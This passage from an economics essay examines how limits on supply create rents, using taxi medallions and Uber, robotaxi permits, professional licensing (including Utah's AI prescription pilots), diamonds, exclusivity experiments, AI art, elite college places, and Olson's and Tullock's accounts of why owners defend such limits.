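| March 2017 | $241,000 (one sale) |
| October 2026 | About $100,000 |

### Uber and the loans

Uber came to New York in 2011 and could compete with taxis without medallions, because its cars used licences for pre-booked rides, which the city did not cap. Its phone app made booking a car almost as quick as hailing one. Monthly taxi rides fell by 26% between January 2013 and January 2016, and by almost half by January 2019, according to figures in the Brooklyn Eagle (2025).

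Inflated prices and heavy borrowing contributed to the crash, along with Uber. A buyer who borrowed $1 million at 5% owed $50,000 a year in interest, more than the $40,000 the medallion earned in the example, so the purchase made sense only if prices kept rising. A New York Times investigation by Rosenthal found that a few industry leaders had pushed prices up and steered thousands of drivers into such loans. One driver, who made about $30,000 that year, signed a contract that required him to pay $1.7 million. The city also took in more than $855 million from selling medallions and taxing resales.

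Almost all of the industry veterans the newspaper interviewed thought prices would have collapsed even without Uber. The formula suggests they were partly right. If buyers stop expecting growth, the price in the example halves to $500,000, even if the taxis lose no passengers. For the price to reach $100,000, the yearly rent would also have to fall from $40,000 to $8,000, and competition from Uber is the most likely reason for that.

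Owners who had bought early could sell at a large profit, while recent buyers were left with the debt. At least eight drivers died by suicide in 2018. After a hunger strike in 2021, the city and the largest lender, the hedge fund Marblegate, agreed to cut many owner-drivers' debts to $200,000 each, of which the city would pay $30,000. Marblegate now owns more than 2,000 medallions, according to Nessen and Khalifeh.

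Passengers gained a good deal, but drivers did not gain much. In 2016 Peter Cohen and colleagues, some of whom worked for Uber, estimated that each dollar Americans spent on its basic service gave them about $1.60 of benefit beyond what they paid. A city report in November 2026 found that yellow cab drivers take home $40,000 to $58,000 a year before tax, and Uber and Lyft drivers up to $54,000 (Khalifeh (2026), in *Fare hikes on yellow taxi cabs could keep drivers out of poverty*).

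Most yellow cab drivers still lease. *Driving to death* (Khalifeh, 2026) describes one who died at work in August. He had been paying a medallion company at least $800 a week, or $41,600 a year, under a contract that would have given him the car after three years. Weekly lease payments have risen 32% since 2022, when fares last rose. The city report suggests regular fare increases to help drivers, but owners will probably get some of the money unless the city also limits what they can charge.

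In August 2018 New York stopped issuing most new licences for Uber-type cars as well, so it now caps both kinds of taxi. A cap also has to be enforced. The city authorised about 850 plates for pedicabs, or cycle rickshaws, in 2009, but by 2024 the city had some 1,200 to 1,500 of them on its streets, and many carried fake papers (Lane, 2026, *NYC pedicab bill looks to pump the brakes on rides*).

### Who may run a driverless taxi

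A robotaxi has no driver to pay, so it may eventually be much cheaper to run than a taxi. In the United States, the federal government regulates how vehicles are built, while states decide whether they may carry passengers without a driver. Many states stop cities from adding their own rules.

| State | Who decides | Position |
|---|---|---|
| Arizona | State | Waymo has sold driverless rides around Phoenix since 2020 |
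| California | Two state agencies | Waymo was the only firm charging for driverless rides at the end of 2025 |
| Nevada | State transport authority | Tesla, Uber and Waymo received permits in August 2026 |
| New York | State, with city permits for tests | The governor withdrew a plan to allow services outside New York City in February 2026 |
| Texas | State | A 2025 law requires state authorisation; cities may not regulate |

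The Nevada permits let Uber, Tesla and Waymo charge for robotaxi rides (Moon, 2026, *Nevada allows Uber, Tesla and Waymo to start paid robotaxi service*). They cover up to 8,000 vehicles in total in Clark County, which includes Las Vegas (Herger, 2026, *8,000 Robotaxis Permitted in Nevada*). That is about 3.3 vehicles for every thousand residents, twice New York's ratio of yellow cabs, though Las Vegas also has many tourists.

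Federal rules matter most for cars without ordinary controls. In July 2026 the federal road safety agency allowed Amazon's Zoox to charge for rides in cars with no steering wheel, subject to state and local approval and a limit of 2,500 vehicles over two years (Funk, *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels*, 2026). *The Trump administration just named a frontrunner in the robotaxi race* (2026), in the libertarian magazine Reason, presents the decision as favouring one company. But Waymo, the market leader, does not need the exemption because its cars have steering wheels.

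The Teamsters, a union that represents many professional drivers, has campaigned for laws requiring a trained person in every autonomous vehicle, on grounds of jobs and safety. Such a law would remove most of the saving from not employing a driver. San Francisco's fire chief complained in 2023 that robotaxis had got in the way of her crews dozens of times. That October a car run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet, and California suspended Cruise's permits. Waymo recalled its software in December 2025 after its cars drove past stopped school buses. But Waymo's own analysis of 127 million driverless miles found about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers would have had. If that is even roughly right, keeping robotaxis off the road means more people die in crashes.

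Cruise never returned, so a reasonable safety decision also left California with one paid driverless service instead of two. Whether permits like these could recreate the old taxi cap depends partly on human drivers. Suppose a ride costs $20 to provide with a driver and $8 without one. If any firm could run robotaxis, fares would fall towards $8. A single permit holder could charge just under $20 and keep nearly $12, but it could not charge more while people were free to drive for a living. If the city also capped human-driven cars, as New York does, the permit holder could charge more than $20.

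So far, robotaxi permits differ from medallions in useful ways. No state has permanently fixed the number of firms, and three rivals in Las Vegas may compete hard. The main obstacle for a newcomer is the cost of developing a car and proving that it is safe. Permits would create the same scarcity as medallions if the limit on vehicles stayed fixed while demand grew. The resulting rent might be harder to see, because it would be part of the share price of a company such as Alphabet, which owns Waymo, rather than the price of a medallion.

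### What a professional licence does to pay

More than a fifth of American workers need a licence to do their jobs. Unlike medallions, most licences are not capped in number. Anyone who completes the training and passes the exam can get one, but the time and money this takes limit entry.

In 2023 the economists Morris Kleiner and Evan Soltas compared occupations that some states license and others do not. They estimated that licensing raises an occupation's wages by about 15%, reduces its employment by about 29%, and overall destroys about 12% of the value the occupation creates for workers and customers combined.

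They found that workers bear about 70% of this loss, despite the higher wages, because the extra pay covers only about 60% of what the required training costs them. New entrants therefore lose most of the apparent rent to tuition and time spent training. People already in the job when the rule arrived benefit most clearly, because states often exempt them from the new requirements and so, like the first medallion holders, they get the higher income without paying for it.

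Customers pay more, but they also value the service more, which is estimated to offset about 80% of the price increase. This suggests that licensing improves quality somewhat, or at least that customers believe it does. The study is less informative about doctors and lawyers, because every state licenses them.

Direct evidence on quality is mixed. Mark Anderson and colleagues found that laws requiring midwives to be licensed reduced deaths in childbirth by roughly 7% in the early twentieth century, when many midwives had no formal training. Kleiner and Robert Kudrle found in 2000 that air force recruits from states with stricter dental licensing did not have healthier teeth than other recruits, although dentists in those states charged more.

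Studies of nurse practitioners, who have less training than doctors, also point both ways. Kleiner and other colleagues found in 2016 that when states let nurse practitioners work more independently, the price of a child's check-up fell by 3% to 16%, with no sign of harm to infants. But David Chan and Yiqun Chen found that in the emergency departments of US veterans' hospitals, nurse practitioners kept patients longer than doctors did, and their patients had more avoidable hospital admissions. Even so, a randomly chosen nurse practitioner did better than a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. A licence is therefore a rough guide to how well someone works, and a direct test of performance could improve on it.

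### Utah lets an AI renew prescriptions

Anyone can get cheap or free advice from a chatbot about a rash or a repeat prescription. But a pharmacist will not dispense a prescription drug without an order from a licensed professional, so the need for that professional's signature limits access to the drug even when advice is easy to get.

In January 2026 Utah became the first state to let an AI system renew prescriptions. A 2024 law lets the state temporarily waive its rules for companies that want to test AI (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026). The company Doctronic may issue 30-, 60- or 90-day renewals for 191 common drugs, but it may not renew controlled substances or write new prescriptions. For now a doctor approves every request, but later a human will check only a sample.

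Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* gives results for the first five months. Out of every 1,000 requests, the AI recommended renewal in 720 and passed 280 to a doctor. The reviewing doctors agreed with about 655 of the 720 recommendations and wanted more information on the other 65. A second doctor reviewed those 65 and approved all but about 22. The doctors thought 31% of the cases the AI had passed to them did not need their attention. The sample was small and the reviewers worked for Doctronic, but the state has since begun an independent review.

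The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the trial only after it had started, and in April asked the state to suspend it. The board argued that every renewal requires a new review of doses, side effects and interactions, and that without one, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years. All 11 members who signed are doctors or physician assistants. They understand the risks better than most people, but they also belong to the professions whose work the AI would do.

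Such conflicts of interest are common on licensing boards. North Carolina's dental board, made up mostly of dentists, ordered non-dentists who charged less to stop whitening teeth, and the US Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that the board was subject to competition law. Utah's trial had the opposite problem, since its five overseers were AI specialists and none was a doctor, according to ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026). The state and its licensing board have since set up a joint working group.

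Utah went further in the autumn, when it authorised Nolla Health's AI to issue first prescriptions for acne creams. The service starts at $4.99 a month, far less than a visit to a dermatologist usually costs. Doctors approve every prescription for the first 100 patients and review those for the next 500 after the AI issues them (ABC News' *Medical company announces program for 'AI-powered prescriptions' in Utah* (2026)). But a state cannot waive federal law, and in ASCO AI in Oncology's *Utah Pilot Tests AI-Issued Initial Prescriptions* (2026), the law professor Sara Gerke asks whether the system is a medical device that needs federal clearance.

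Each waiver goes to a named company. According to *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides the state showed the board, about 40 more proposals were awaiting review at some point in 2026. If approvals come slowly, the few companies that have one will compete mainly with doctors and can base their prices on what doctors charge. A general licence for AI systems would be open to any company that met the standard. Utah is considering one that would include federal testing and a monitored "digital residency", and legislators in Iowa and Idaho have introduced bills to license AI medical services.

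### Therapy and legal advice

Illinois, by contrast, passed a law in August 2025 that bars anyone from offering therapy through AI unless a licensed professional conducts it. Therapists may use AI for notes and scheduling, but not to make treatment decisions or to talk to clients as a therapist would. Each violation can bring a fine of up to $10,000.

Supporters of such laws point to chatbots that have encouraged delusions or failed to respond properly to suicidal users. But in a 2025 trial of Therabot, a therapy chatbot built by Dartmouth College researchers, symptoms of depression fell by about half among users with depression. The comparison group was on a waiting list, and staff monitored the conversations, so the trial did not show that the chatbot was as good as a therapist or safe without supervision. Many people who need therapy are also on a waiting list, however, and the Illinois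 law makes no exception for a product that has done well in trials. A company can also avoid the law by calling its chatbot a companion or a wellness coach, which gives users much the same conversation with fewer safeguards.

Every US state restricts the practice of law to licensed lawyers, though the definitions are vague. People without a licence can usually give general information about the law, but may break it by advising someone on a particular case. In 2025 a federal appeals court set aside an order that had protected a New York charity, Upsolve, which wanted to train non-lawyers to give free advice to people sued over debts. In March 2026 an insurance company sued OpenAI in Illinois, alleging that ChatGPT had practised law without a licence by helping a woman try to reopen a case she had settled.

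These rules do little to stop people from asking a chatbot for legal help. They matter more to companies that want to sell a service in which they handle clients' cases and take responsibility for their advice. For most low-income Americans, the alternative to an AI is no lawyer. The Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid, reported in 2022 that low-income Americans got no help or not enough with 92% of their serious civil legal problems.

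### How accurate is accurate enough?

Supporters of professional licences argue that patients and clients often cannot judge the quality of what they buy, even afterwards, because someone may recover despite bad treatment or lose a case despite good advice. They also argue that someone must be accountable when things go wrong.

Accuracy bears mainly on the first claim, and most of the evidence so far measures how often the AI agrees with doctors. Doctronic told regulators that its treatment plans matched physicians' in 99.2% of 500 urgent-care cases, according to KSL's *AI technology set to transform drug prescription renewals in Utah*. Agreement is a limited test because doctors make mistakes, and because an AI could match them on every easy case but miss the rare dangerous one. Trials that tracked patients' health would be more convincing, especially if they compared the AI with the care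 people get now, including cases where they get none.

Detecting rare harms also takes many patients. If a system treats n patients without a serious injury, one can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n. Nolla can move to a new stage only if it has had no serious adverse events. If none of the 500 patients in its second stage has one, that will rule out a rate above about 1 in 170 at that confidence. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 10,000 would take 30,000 patients. A cheap app could feasibly treat that many, and regulators seldom have such data on an individual doctor.

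If AI systems passed tests of that kind, it would be hard to justify making every patient pay for a human signature on routine work. The case for licences would be stronger if errors clustered among patients who describe their symptoms poorly, or if a software update made a safe system worse. A faulty update could affect all of the system's users on the same day, far more people than one careless doctor could harm.

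Better accuracy does not settle who pays for the remaining mistakes. The health law scholar Michelle Mello considers Utah's contract unclear about Doctronic's responsibility if an error injures a patient, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*. Doctors usually carry insurance and can lose their licences. A state could require an AI company to accept liability and carry insurance, and could withdraw its permission to operate, without requiring a doctor to approve each prescription.

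## Diamonds, original art and places at elite universities

A state could make acne cream cheaper by licensing more companies to prescribe it, but a town can have only one richest resident. The British economist Fred Hirsch built a theory of economic growth on this difference in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976). Growth can give every household enough to eat and a car, but Hirsch argues in the chapter *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity* that it cannot satisfy everyone's wish for distinction, exclusive access or leadership.

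### Why everyone can pay more for the same places

Hirsch coined the term "positional goods" but never defined it clearly. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, concludes that Hirsch meant scarce goods whose supply is fixed or nearly fixed for at least some years, unless quality is allowed to fall. This definition includes a beach that people want only for the sea, so it is broader than goods valued for how their owners rank against other people. The narrower meaning is closer to that of the economist Robert Frank, who calls a good positional if its value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind.

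Hirsch described three things that can happen when too many people want such a good. If nothing keeps them out, they crowd it, as when families move to the edge of a city for the countryside and later find another suburb between them and the fields. If the good has an owner, the richest bidders get it, as with homes in sought-after places. If employers or colleges choose among applicants, applicants must do more and more to qualify.

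Suppose 1,000 people compete for 100 senior jobs, and each spends $5,000 on a certificate. Then each spends another $20,000 on a second certificate to stay ahead. The same 100 people get the jobs, but the applicants have spent an extra $20 million in total. None of them could safely have skipped the second certificate. Hirsch compared this to a crowd in which everyone stands on tiptoe and nobody sees better.

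The second certificate may teach something useful, so some of the money may be well spent. Bidding is also less wasteful than it looks, because the buyer's extra money goes to the seller. But Tyssedal points out that people may work longer hours to keep up with other bidders, and nobody receives the leisure they give up.

### De Beers and stones from a laboratory

Diamonds were rare until prospectors found large deposits in South Africa in the late 1860s. Cecil Rhodes founded De Beers in 1888 to bring the main mines under one owner. For most of the twentieth century the company controlled 80% or more of the trade in rough diamonds. It mined its own stones, bought other producers' stones, and held some back when demand was weak. About ten times a year it offered the rest to selected dealers, who usually had to take or refuse a whole box at De Beers's price.

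De Beers also tried to increase demand. Its 1947 slogan, "A diamond is forever", encouraged couples to buy diamonds and discouraged owners from selling them, which helped keep second-hand stones off the market.

De Beers's control of the diamond supply weakened in the 1990s as producers in Russia, Australia and Canada sold more stones independently. In 2000 the company stopped trying to manage world supply. Competition from other mines had therefore ended its control before lab-grown diamonds became serious competitors.

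General Electric announced the first reliable method of making diamonds in 1955, but it took until the 2010s for gem-quality stones to become cheap enough for a mass market. They are real diamonds, and a jeweller needs special instruments to tell them from mined ones. Any company can buy the machines that grow them, and producers in India and China expanded quickly. These are rough US shop prices for a good one-carat stone:

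| | 2016 | Early 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mined | $6,000 | $4,000 |
| Laboratory-grown | $5,000 | $800 |
| Difference | $1,000 | $3,200 |

The premium for a mined stone more than tripled, but mining companies were worse off because they sold fewer stones at lower prices. Anglo American, the main owner of De Beers, cut De Beers's book value by $1.6 billion in early 2024 and by another $2.9 billion a year later. Weak demand in China also lowered prices, so lab-grown stones account for only part of the fall.

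Some buyers still pay the premium for a mined stone because a grading laboratory can certify where it came from, and because they want an engagement ring to be a costly gift and think an $800 stone is too cheap. But wedding guests cannot tell a mined stone from a laboratory-grown one. In a survey by the wedding website The Knot, more than half of the American couples who bought engagement rings for weddings in 2024 had chosen a laboratory-grown centre stone. As laboratory-grown stones become normal, a mined stone will probably impress fewer people.

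De Beers's shareholders and Botswana received much of the rent while supply was tight. Botswana's government has relied on diamonds for about a third of its revenue and now has to manage with less. People who already owned diamonds gained little, since jewellers often pay half the shop price or less for a used stone. Most of the saving from lab-grown diamonds has gone to couples buying rings, and the companies that grow the stones have kept little. WD Lab Grown Diamonds, one of the largest in America, filed for bankruptcy in 2023.

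### Paying more because others cannot buy

De Beers limited supply to raise the price along a given demand curve, like the single seller in the worked example. A limit may also increase demand if people want a thing more because others can't have it. *Superiority-Seeking and the Preference for Exclusion* (Imas and Madarász, 2023) reports four experiments that tested this.

In the first experiment, 118 people from a university pool sat in groups of four, six or eight. Each had earned $15 and could spend it on a T-shirt made for the experiment. They wrote down the most they would pay, and the experimenter then drew a price at random. Anyone who had offered more bought a shirt at the drawn price, so nobody could gain by understating their offer. In some groups, the experimenter first rolled a die to bar between one and three people from buying. The people still allowed to buy in those groups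 made a median offer of $5, compared with $2.50 in groups where everyone could buy. The average offer rose less, by nearly 50%.

In the second experiment, which had 274 participants, each group bid on a single shirt. In groups of six, barring two people at random from bidding raised the seller's expected revenue from $3.03 to $4.14. Barring the people who wanted the shirt least had much less effect.

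Imas and Madarász ran the third experiment online with 446 people, who could buy a print of a painting by one of the two economists. Some participants learned that three others wanted the print at least as much as they did. Their average offer rose from $3.67 when one of the three might be barred from buying it to $4.35 when all three might be. Participants who learned that the others wanted it less did not raise their offers. Nobody knew who the other participants were, so showing off is an unlikely explanation. Some people seem to have enjoyed having what others wanted and could not get. About half of the first group offered more when more of the others might be barred, and a fifth offered less.

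In the last experiment, 100 people made offers for the same print in two situations. The median offer was $4 when all of them could buy and $6 when a random draw would bar 40 of them from buying. So Imas's summary, that willingness to pay roughly doubled, fits the first experiment better than the last. The sums were also small, and a student's willingness to pay an extra $2.50 for a T-shirt is only weak evidence of why someone else pays $10,000 for a handbag.

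Some brands act as if exclusion increases demand. Imas and Madarász mention Supreme, a streetwear company worth $2.1 billion in 2020, which sells fairly ordinary clothes in small batches that run out within minutes. Supreme could charge more. Because it doesn't, people at the front of the queue can resell the clothes at a profit and receive part of the rent.

### Who made the picture

AI can produce a new picture for a few cents, and a printer can copy it any number of times, but an artist can still promise to print only one copy. Imas and Graelin Mandel tested whether buyers value that promise equally for human and AI work by asking people to bid for art prints described as involving different amounts of AI. Being the only copy rather than one of many added 44% to the value of a human-made print and 21% to that of an AI-generated one. Imas and Mandel think buyers regard anything AI makes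 as easy to reproduce, however few copies exist.

The human-made print would sell for 44% more as the only copy than as one of many, and the AI print for 21% more. Imas's essay does not say how many people took part, so it is hard to judge how reliable the gap is. The AI print's gain suggests that a seller can make AI art exclusive too. *Ways of Seeing, and Selling, AI Art* (2025) reports that Christie's auction *Augmented Intelligence* brought in $728,784, including $277,200 for a single work by Refik Anadol. He was already well known, and an unknown person with the same software could not have charged that much.

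Buyers often cannot tell whether a person made a work of art, so they value the belief that one did. *Beauty Is Human* (2026) analyses a test in which 11,123 people judged which of 50 pictures were human-made and named a favourite. The two most popular favourites were AI-generated, but people tended to choose a picture they believed a human had made. The participants were readers of one blog who chose to take part, so other buyers may differ.

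The preference for human work does not always lead people to pay more. Abel and Johnson (2025), in *AI Bias for Creative Writing*, gave 654 people the beginning of a short story by ChatGPT and told some of them that a human had written it. Those who believed AI had written it rated it lower. Yet Abel and Johnson explain in Stuff (2025) that most people were willing to spend as much time and money to finish the story, whichever label they saw. A reader does not need to be a story's only reader, which may be why the story's origin mattered less than a print's.

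In experiments described by Columbia Business School, a "human-made" label raised the perceived value of a picture only when people saw it next to pictures labelled as AI art. If that holds in real markets, an abundance of AI pictures could help human artists whose buyers trust the label, even as it takes work from illustrators whose clients just need a picture.

Limiting copies does not make an original valuable if nobody wants it. In *Artificial Authenticity*, Adler (2023) compares the art market with the market for non-fungible tokens (NFTs), digital records of who owns a particular item, often a picture that anyone can download for free. Both markets depend on sharply distinguishing the original from its copies. In 2021 a buyer paid $69 million for an NFT by the artist Beeple, but by the end of 2023 most NFT collections were close to worthless, even though each token was still unique.

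Even when a work keeps its value, much of the gain may go to whoever bought it early. The collector Robert Scull paid $900 for Robert Rauschenberg's *Thaw* in 1958 and sold it for $85,000 in 1973. Rauschenberg received nothing from the resale. European Union law now gives artists a share of resales through dealers and auction houses, up to €12,500 a sale. The United States has no such federal rule. Artists can benefit indirectly from high resale prices by charging more for new work.

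### More applicants for the same number of places

American college enrolment has more than doubled since 1970, but the most famous colleges have hardly grown. Over about 30 years, enrolment rose by 60% at less selective colleges and by an average of 7% at the most selective private ones, according to BestColleges' *Why Won't Elite Colleges Increase Enrollment?*. Yale received 9,331 applications in 1979 and 30,932 in 2015, while its entering class grew from 1,346 students to 1,360 (Blair and Smetters, 2019).

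*Why Don't Elite Colleges Expand Supply?* considers simpler explanations and finds that they do not fit. It proposes that colleges compete for prestige, measured by how small a share of applicants a college admits compared with its rivals. A college that cares enough about prestige responds to more applications by admitting a smaller share of them, while one that cares less expands. The paper's model reproduces the falling admission rates at elite colleges only when it includes prestige. This supports the explanation but does not prove it, because the model was fitted to the same pattern. Yale did later expand, adding about 200 places a year from 2017.

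Suppose ten colleges each have 30,000 applicants and admit 1,500, or 5%. If one of them doubles its places, its admission rate rises to 10% and it looks the least selective of the ten. They would all still look equally selective if every college doubled its places. Blair and Smetters therefore find that letting elite colleges coordinate their admissions could make everyone better off, although competition law would make such an agreement risky.

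A place at Yale combines things Yale could offer to more people, such as teaching and libraries, with a high rank that only a few colleges can hold. However many students the ten best colleges admit, only ten colleges can be in the top ten. Similarly, an artist who makes a numbered edition of twenty prints could give the same picture to another thousand people, but not the experience of owning one of only twenty.

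Stacy Dale and Alan Krueger found in 2002 that students who had applied to and been accepted by similar colleges later earned about the same, whether or not they attended a more selective one. Students from poor families were an exception. In 2023 Raj Chetty, David Deming and John Friedman compared applicants admitted from the waiting lists of 12 leading private colleges with those who were not. They too found little effect on average earnings. But attending one of these colleges instead of a leading public university raised a student's chance of reaching the top 1% of earners by about half, and roughly tripled the chance of working for a prestigious firm.

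These results do not mean that doubling the places would double the benefit. Only 1% of people can be in the top 1%, so an extra graduate who gets there pushes someone else out. Society gains only if the college teaches people to do the jobs at the top better, or if its graduates do them better than the people they displace.

Yale does not sell its places to the highest bidder, and it gives many students large discounts. In a scheme that prosecutors exposed in 2019, one family paid $1.2 million in bribes for a place there, which suggests how much Yale could charge at auction. Much of the value of a place therefore goes to the student who gets it. Chetty and his colleagues found that children from the richest 1% of families were more than twice as likely to attend one of 12 elite colleges as middle-class children with the same test scores. The colleges gain prestige and donations, and private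 tutors and admissions consultants earn fees from families trying to get in. Older graduates benefit too, because their colleges have become much harder to get into since they left.

### Can everyone be good at something?

Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch's Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have a limited supply but thinks Hirsch takes the idea in "a needlessly gloomy direction". People can compete in many different rankings, which is one reason to be less gloomy. The philosopher Robert Nozick argued in 1974 that a society could avoid wide differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which abilities and achievements mattered most. For example, a mediocre lawyer may be the best climber in her club and care more about climbing than about law.

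Suppose being in the top tenth of a ranking gives a person high status. With one ranking, 10 people in every 100 have it. With ten unrelated rankings, about 65 in every 100 are in the top tenth of at least one. But if the same people are in the top tenth of every ranking, the number is still 10. The reply depends on whether the rankings are unrelated and whether people care about the ones in which they do well.

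In 2012 the psychologist Cameron Anderson and colleagues found that the respect people received within their own groups, such as student clubs, predicted their happiness better than their income or education did. People can form more of these groups as they gain free time, which would require no new inventions from AI.

However, money is still a ranking that most people share. In a survey that Sara Solnick and David Hemenway published in 1998, about half the respondents said they would rather earn $50,000 when others earned $25,000 than $100,000 when others earned $200,000. The question was hypothetical, and the respondents were staff and students at one university. But Erzo Luttmer found in 2005 that Americans with richer neighbours reported being less happy than people with similar incomes elsewhere, especially if they often socialised with those neighbours.

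Separate rankings also do not increase the supply of scarce things that people want for their own sake. The best climber in the club may have all the status she wants, but she cannot outbid a banker for a house by the sea. As Tyssedal notes, Hirsch expected wasteful competition for such goods even among people who do not care about status. The reply works fairly well against the claim that the total amount of status is fixed, but it does not answer this part of Hirsch's argument.

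### Will cheap production move value towards status?

In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) predict that AI will push the price of any measurable work towards the cost of the computing it uses. They expect rents to move mainly to reliable data for checking AI's work, proof of where things came from, and insurance against AI's mistakes. They also expect people to find work as creators in a "non-measurable economy", where value depends on status, human connection and coordination.

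Diamonds are a partial counterexample to this theoretical prediction. When laboratories made diamonds cheap, many buyers decided that the cheap ones were good enough instead of moving their money to mined stones. Mined stones, the older status good, lost value.

Cheaper production can also make exclusion less profitable. If the seller in Imas and Madarász's last experiment charges the median offer, half of those allowed to buy will do so. It sells 50 prints at $4 if everyone may buy, or 30 at $6 if it bars 40 people. When a print costs $3 to make, barring people raises profit from $50 to $90. When a print costs nothing to make, barring people lowers profit from $200 to $180, because the seller loses the full price on each lost sale. Imas and Madarász found that, with the best price in each case, exclusion raised profit if a print cost at least $2 to supply. A fashion house whose bags became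 almost free to make would therefore have more reason to sell them widely, unless its customers wanted exclusivity much more than the people in the experiment did.

People will not necessarily seek more status as they get richer. *Are there social limits to growth?*, a paper from Norway's statistics office, argues against Hirsch that prices adjust. When richer people bid for a fixed amount of status, it becomes more expensive compared with ordinary goods, so they may put their effort into ordinary goods instead. Theory alone does not settle whether this price effect is larger than the effect of higher incomes.

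The prediction about proof of origin looks stronger. Buyers often cannot see how a diamond or picture was made, so they need someone they trust to tell them. Grading laboratories already charge to certify that a diamond was mined. If human-made pictures keep their premium, some of it may go to whoever can show that a person made them.

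## What the cases share and how owners defend a limit

Other mines and then laboratories ended De Beers's control of diamonds, while places at the most famous colleges are harder to get than ever. The table compares these and the other cases. Taxis represent licences in general, and status goods have two rows because their outcomes differed so much.

| Case | Who sets the limit | Does it expire? | Could supply grow? | Who receives most of the gap | What ended or weakened it |
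|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recorded music | Legislatures, through copyright | After many decades | Yes, almost free | Record labels | File sharing, then cheap subscriptions |
| Semaglutide | Patent offices and drug regulators | 2026 in India and Canada, 2031 or later in the US | Yes | Novo Nordisk | Expiry, where it has come |
| Photoshop | Adobe, through secret code, licences and file formats | No fixed date | Yes, almost free | Adobe | AI-written copies, with no known effect on prices yet |
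| AI chips and memory | A few manufacturers | No fixed date | Yes, in two or three years | Nvidia, TSMC and SK hynix | New factories, in earlier booms |
| City land | Geography and local councils | No | Homes can, land cannot | Landowners | Looser building rules in Auckland |
| Taxi medallions | New York City | No | Yes | People who bought early | Uber |
| Diamonds | De Beers, until 2000 | No fixed date | Yes | De Beers and Botswana | Other mines, then laboratories |
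| Elite college places | The colleges | No | Places can, top ranks cannot | Students who get in | Nothing so far |

Auckland's limit is the only one in the table that a government deliberately loosened to make something cheaper. In most of the other cases, the limit reached its expiry date or someone found another way to serve the same customers.

A limit with an end date lapses unless legislators extend it. Once a patent expires, its owner needs a new law to keep competitors away. Taxi caps and height limits have no end date, so opponents need a new law to remove them, and the owners who benefit only have to block it.

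Rivals can sometimes get around a limit without a change in the law, as Uber did. Whether they can depends largely on whether they need the holder's consent. Anyone may write an image editor that works like Photoshop, but a streaming service needs a licence from the record labels, even if its app costs little to build.

No law can put everyone at the top of a ranking, but people can stop caring about the ranking, as partly happened with mined diamonds.

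### Why buyers rarely organise

Buyers usually outnumber the owners of a limit by thousands to one, yet in a democracy they seldom vote it away. The economist Mancur Olson explained why in a 1965 book. As Olson (2008) restates it in *collective action*, everyone in a group enjoys what the group wins, including members who did nothing to help. A tariff raises the price of a crop for every farmer who grows it, including one who pays no dues to the organisation that lobbied for the tariff. His dues alone would hardly have decided the vote.

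The larger a group is, the more its members are tempted to leave the work to others. Suppose a rule costs ten million buyers $10 each a year and brings four firms $25 million each, and a $1 million campaign would decide whether the rule survives. Any one of the firms would come out ahead by paying for the whole campaign. A buyer who did the same would spend $1 million to save $10 a year, and a buyer who gave $5 could not expect to change the result.

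Large groups can organise if they offer members something outsiders do not get, which Olson calls a selective incentive. Some unions have made membership a condition of employment, and associations of doctors and lawyers offer insurance, journals and referrals. People who want to enter a closed trade have nothing similar to offer one another. Olson concludes that organised action tends to favour people who are already well placed.

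The data-centre votes of November 2026 fit Olson's argument badly, since thousands of residents beat some of the richest companies in the world. But voting takes little effort, and many households expected a loss they would notice. Under Olson's argument, owners also have no advantage over a large rival such as Uber, which had as much reason to fight for entry to New York as the medallion owners had to keep it out.

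### Tullock's trap

Some owners defend a limit that has never made them rich. Tullock (1975), in *The Transitional Gains Trap*, argued that a government privilege mainly benefits the people who hold it when it begins. Later holders pay a price that already includes the expected gains, so they do "no better than normal", but they lose heavily if the government ends the privilege.

In the earlier example, an investor paid $500,000 for a medallion that earned $40,000 a year in rent. If the city lifts the cap the next day, he loses the $500,000 and the seller keeps it, so he will fight for the cap as hard as someone who paid $10 in 1937.

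Buyers would still pay something for a medallion during a phase-out of the cap, though Kay (2004), in *Nobody wins when there are too few taxis*, doubts that a phase-out would help and asks who would want to buy an asset that is certain to lose value. At a discount rate of 8%, a $500,000 medallion would be worth about $268,000 if it had ten years left to run. Its owner would lose the other $232,000 on the day of the announcement, so he has good reason to oppose a phase-out too. The people who gain from abolition could compensate him, but Offsetting Behaviour's *Liquor traps* (2013) warns that this is very hard to do because voters regularly oppose changes that would make them better off.

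Dublin had already reversed the damage from such a scheme, which Kay considers irreversible. Kay mentions a plan there to give new taxi licences to existing operators, who could sell them to newcomers. Ireland's High Court struck down the plan in October 2000, ruling that the government could not restrict taxi numbers to protect existing owners. The government then opened the trade, and the number of taxis in the city roughly tripled in about two years. Owners lost most of their licences' value, and some later received modest hardship payments. The court could act where elected politicians had not dared to because judges did not need the taxi owners' votes.

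Tullock's account also assumes that buyers foresee how valuable a privilege will become. According to the Manhattan Institute, the price of a New York medallion rose by more than 2,700% from 1975 to 2013, compared with 1,675% for the Dow Jones share index. People who bought in 1975 therefore earned much more than a normal return, even though the cap was already 38 years old.

The trap can arise even without a permit that owners can sell. *Transitional Gains and Transfers* (Tullock, 1986) describes the first graduates of South Carolina's state university, who gained because few people had a degree that marked them as upper class. More students then enrolled, until a degree paid no better than going straight to work. Licensed professionals are in much the same position, because they could lose what they invested in training if the state dropped the requirement.

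### Twenty more years for Mickey Mouse

The US Copyright Term Extension Act of 1998 is a good test of both arguments. It added 20 years to copyrights, including those on existing works. Protection now lasts for the author's life plus 70 years, or generally 95 years for a company's works. Without the Act, Disney's rights in *Steamboat Willie*, the 1928 cartoon that introduced Mickey Mouse, would have ended in 2003.

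Disney spent $1.5 million on lobbying in 1997, and its political action committee, which raises money for candidates, gave $800,000 in 1997–98, according to ProMarket, a blog at the University of Chicago. FindLaw puts donations by Disney, other studios, record labels and their allies at more than $6.3 million over those two years. Eagle Forum (1998), a conservative group that criticised the law, reported that ten of the House bill's 13 sponsors had received money from Disney's committee.

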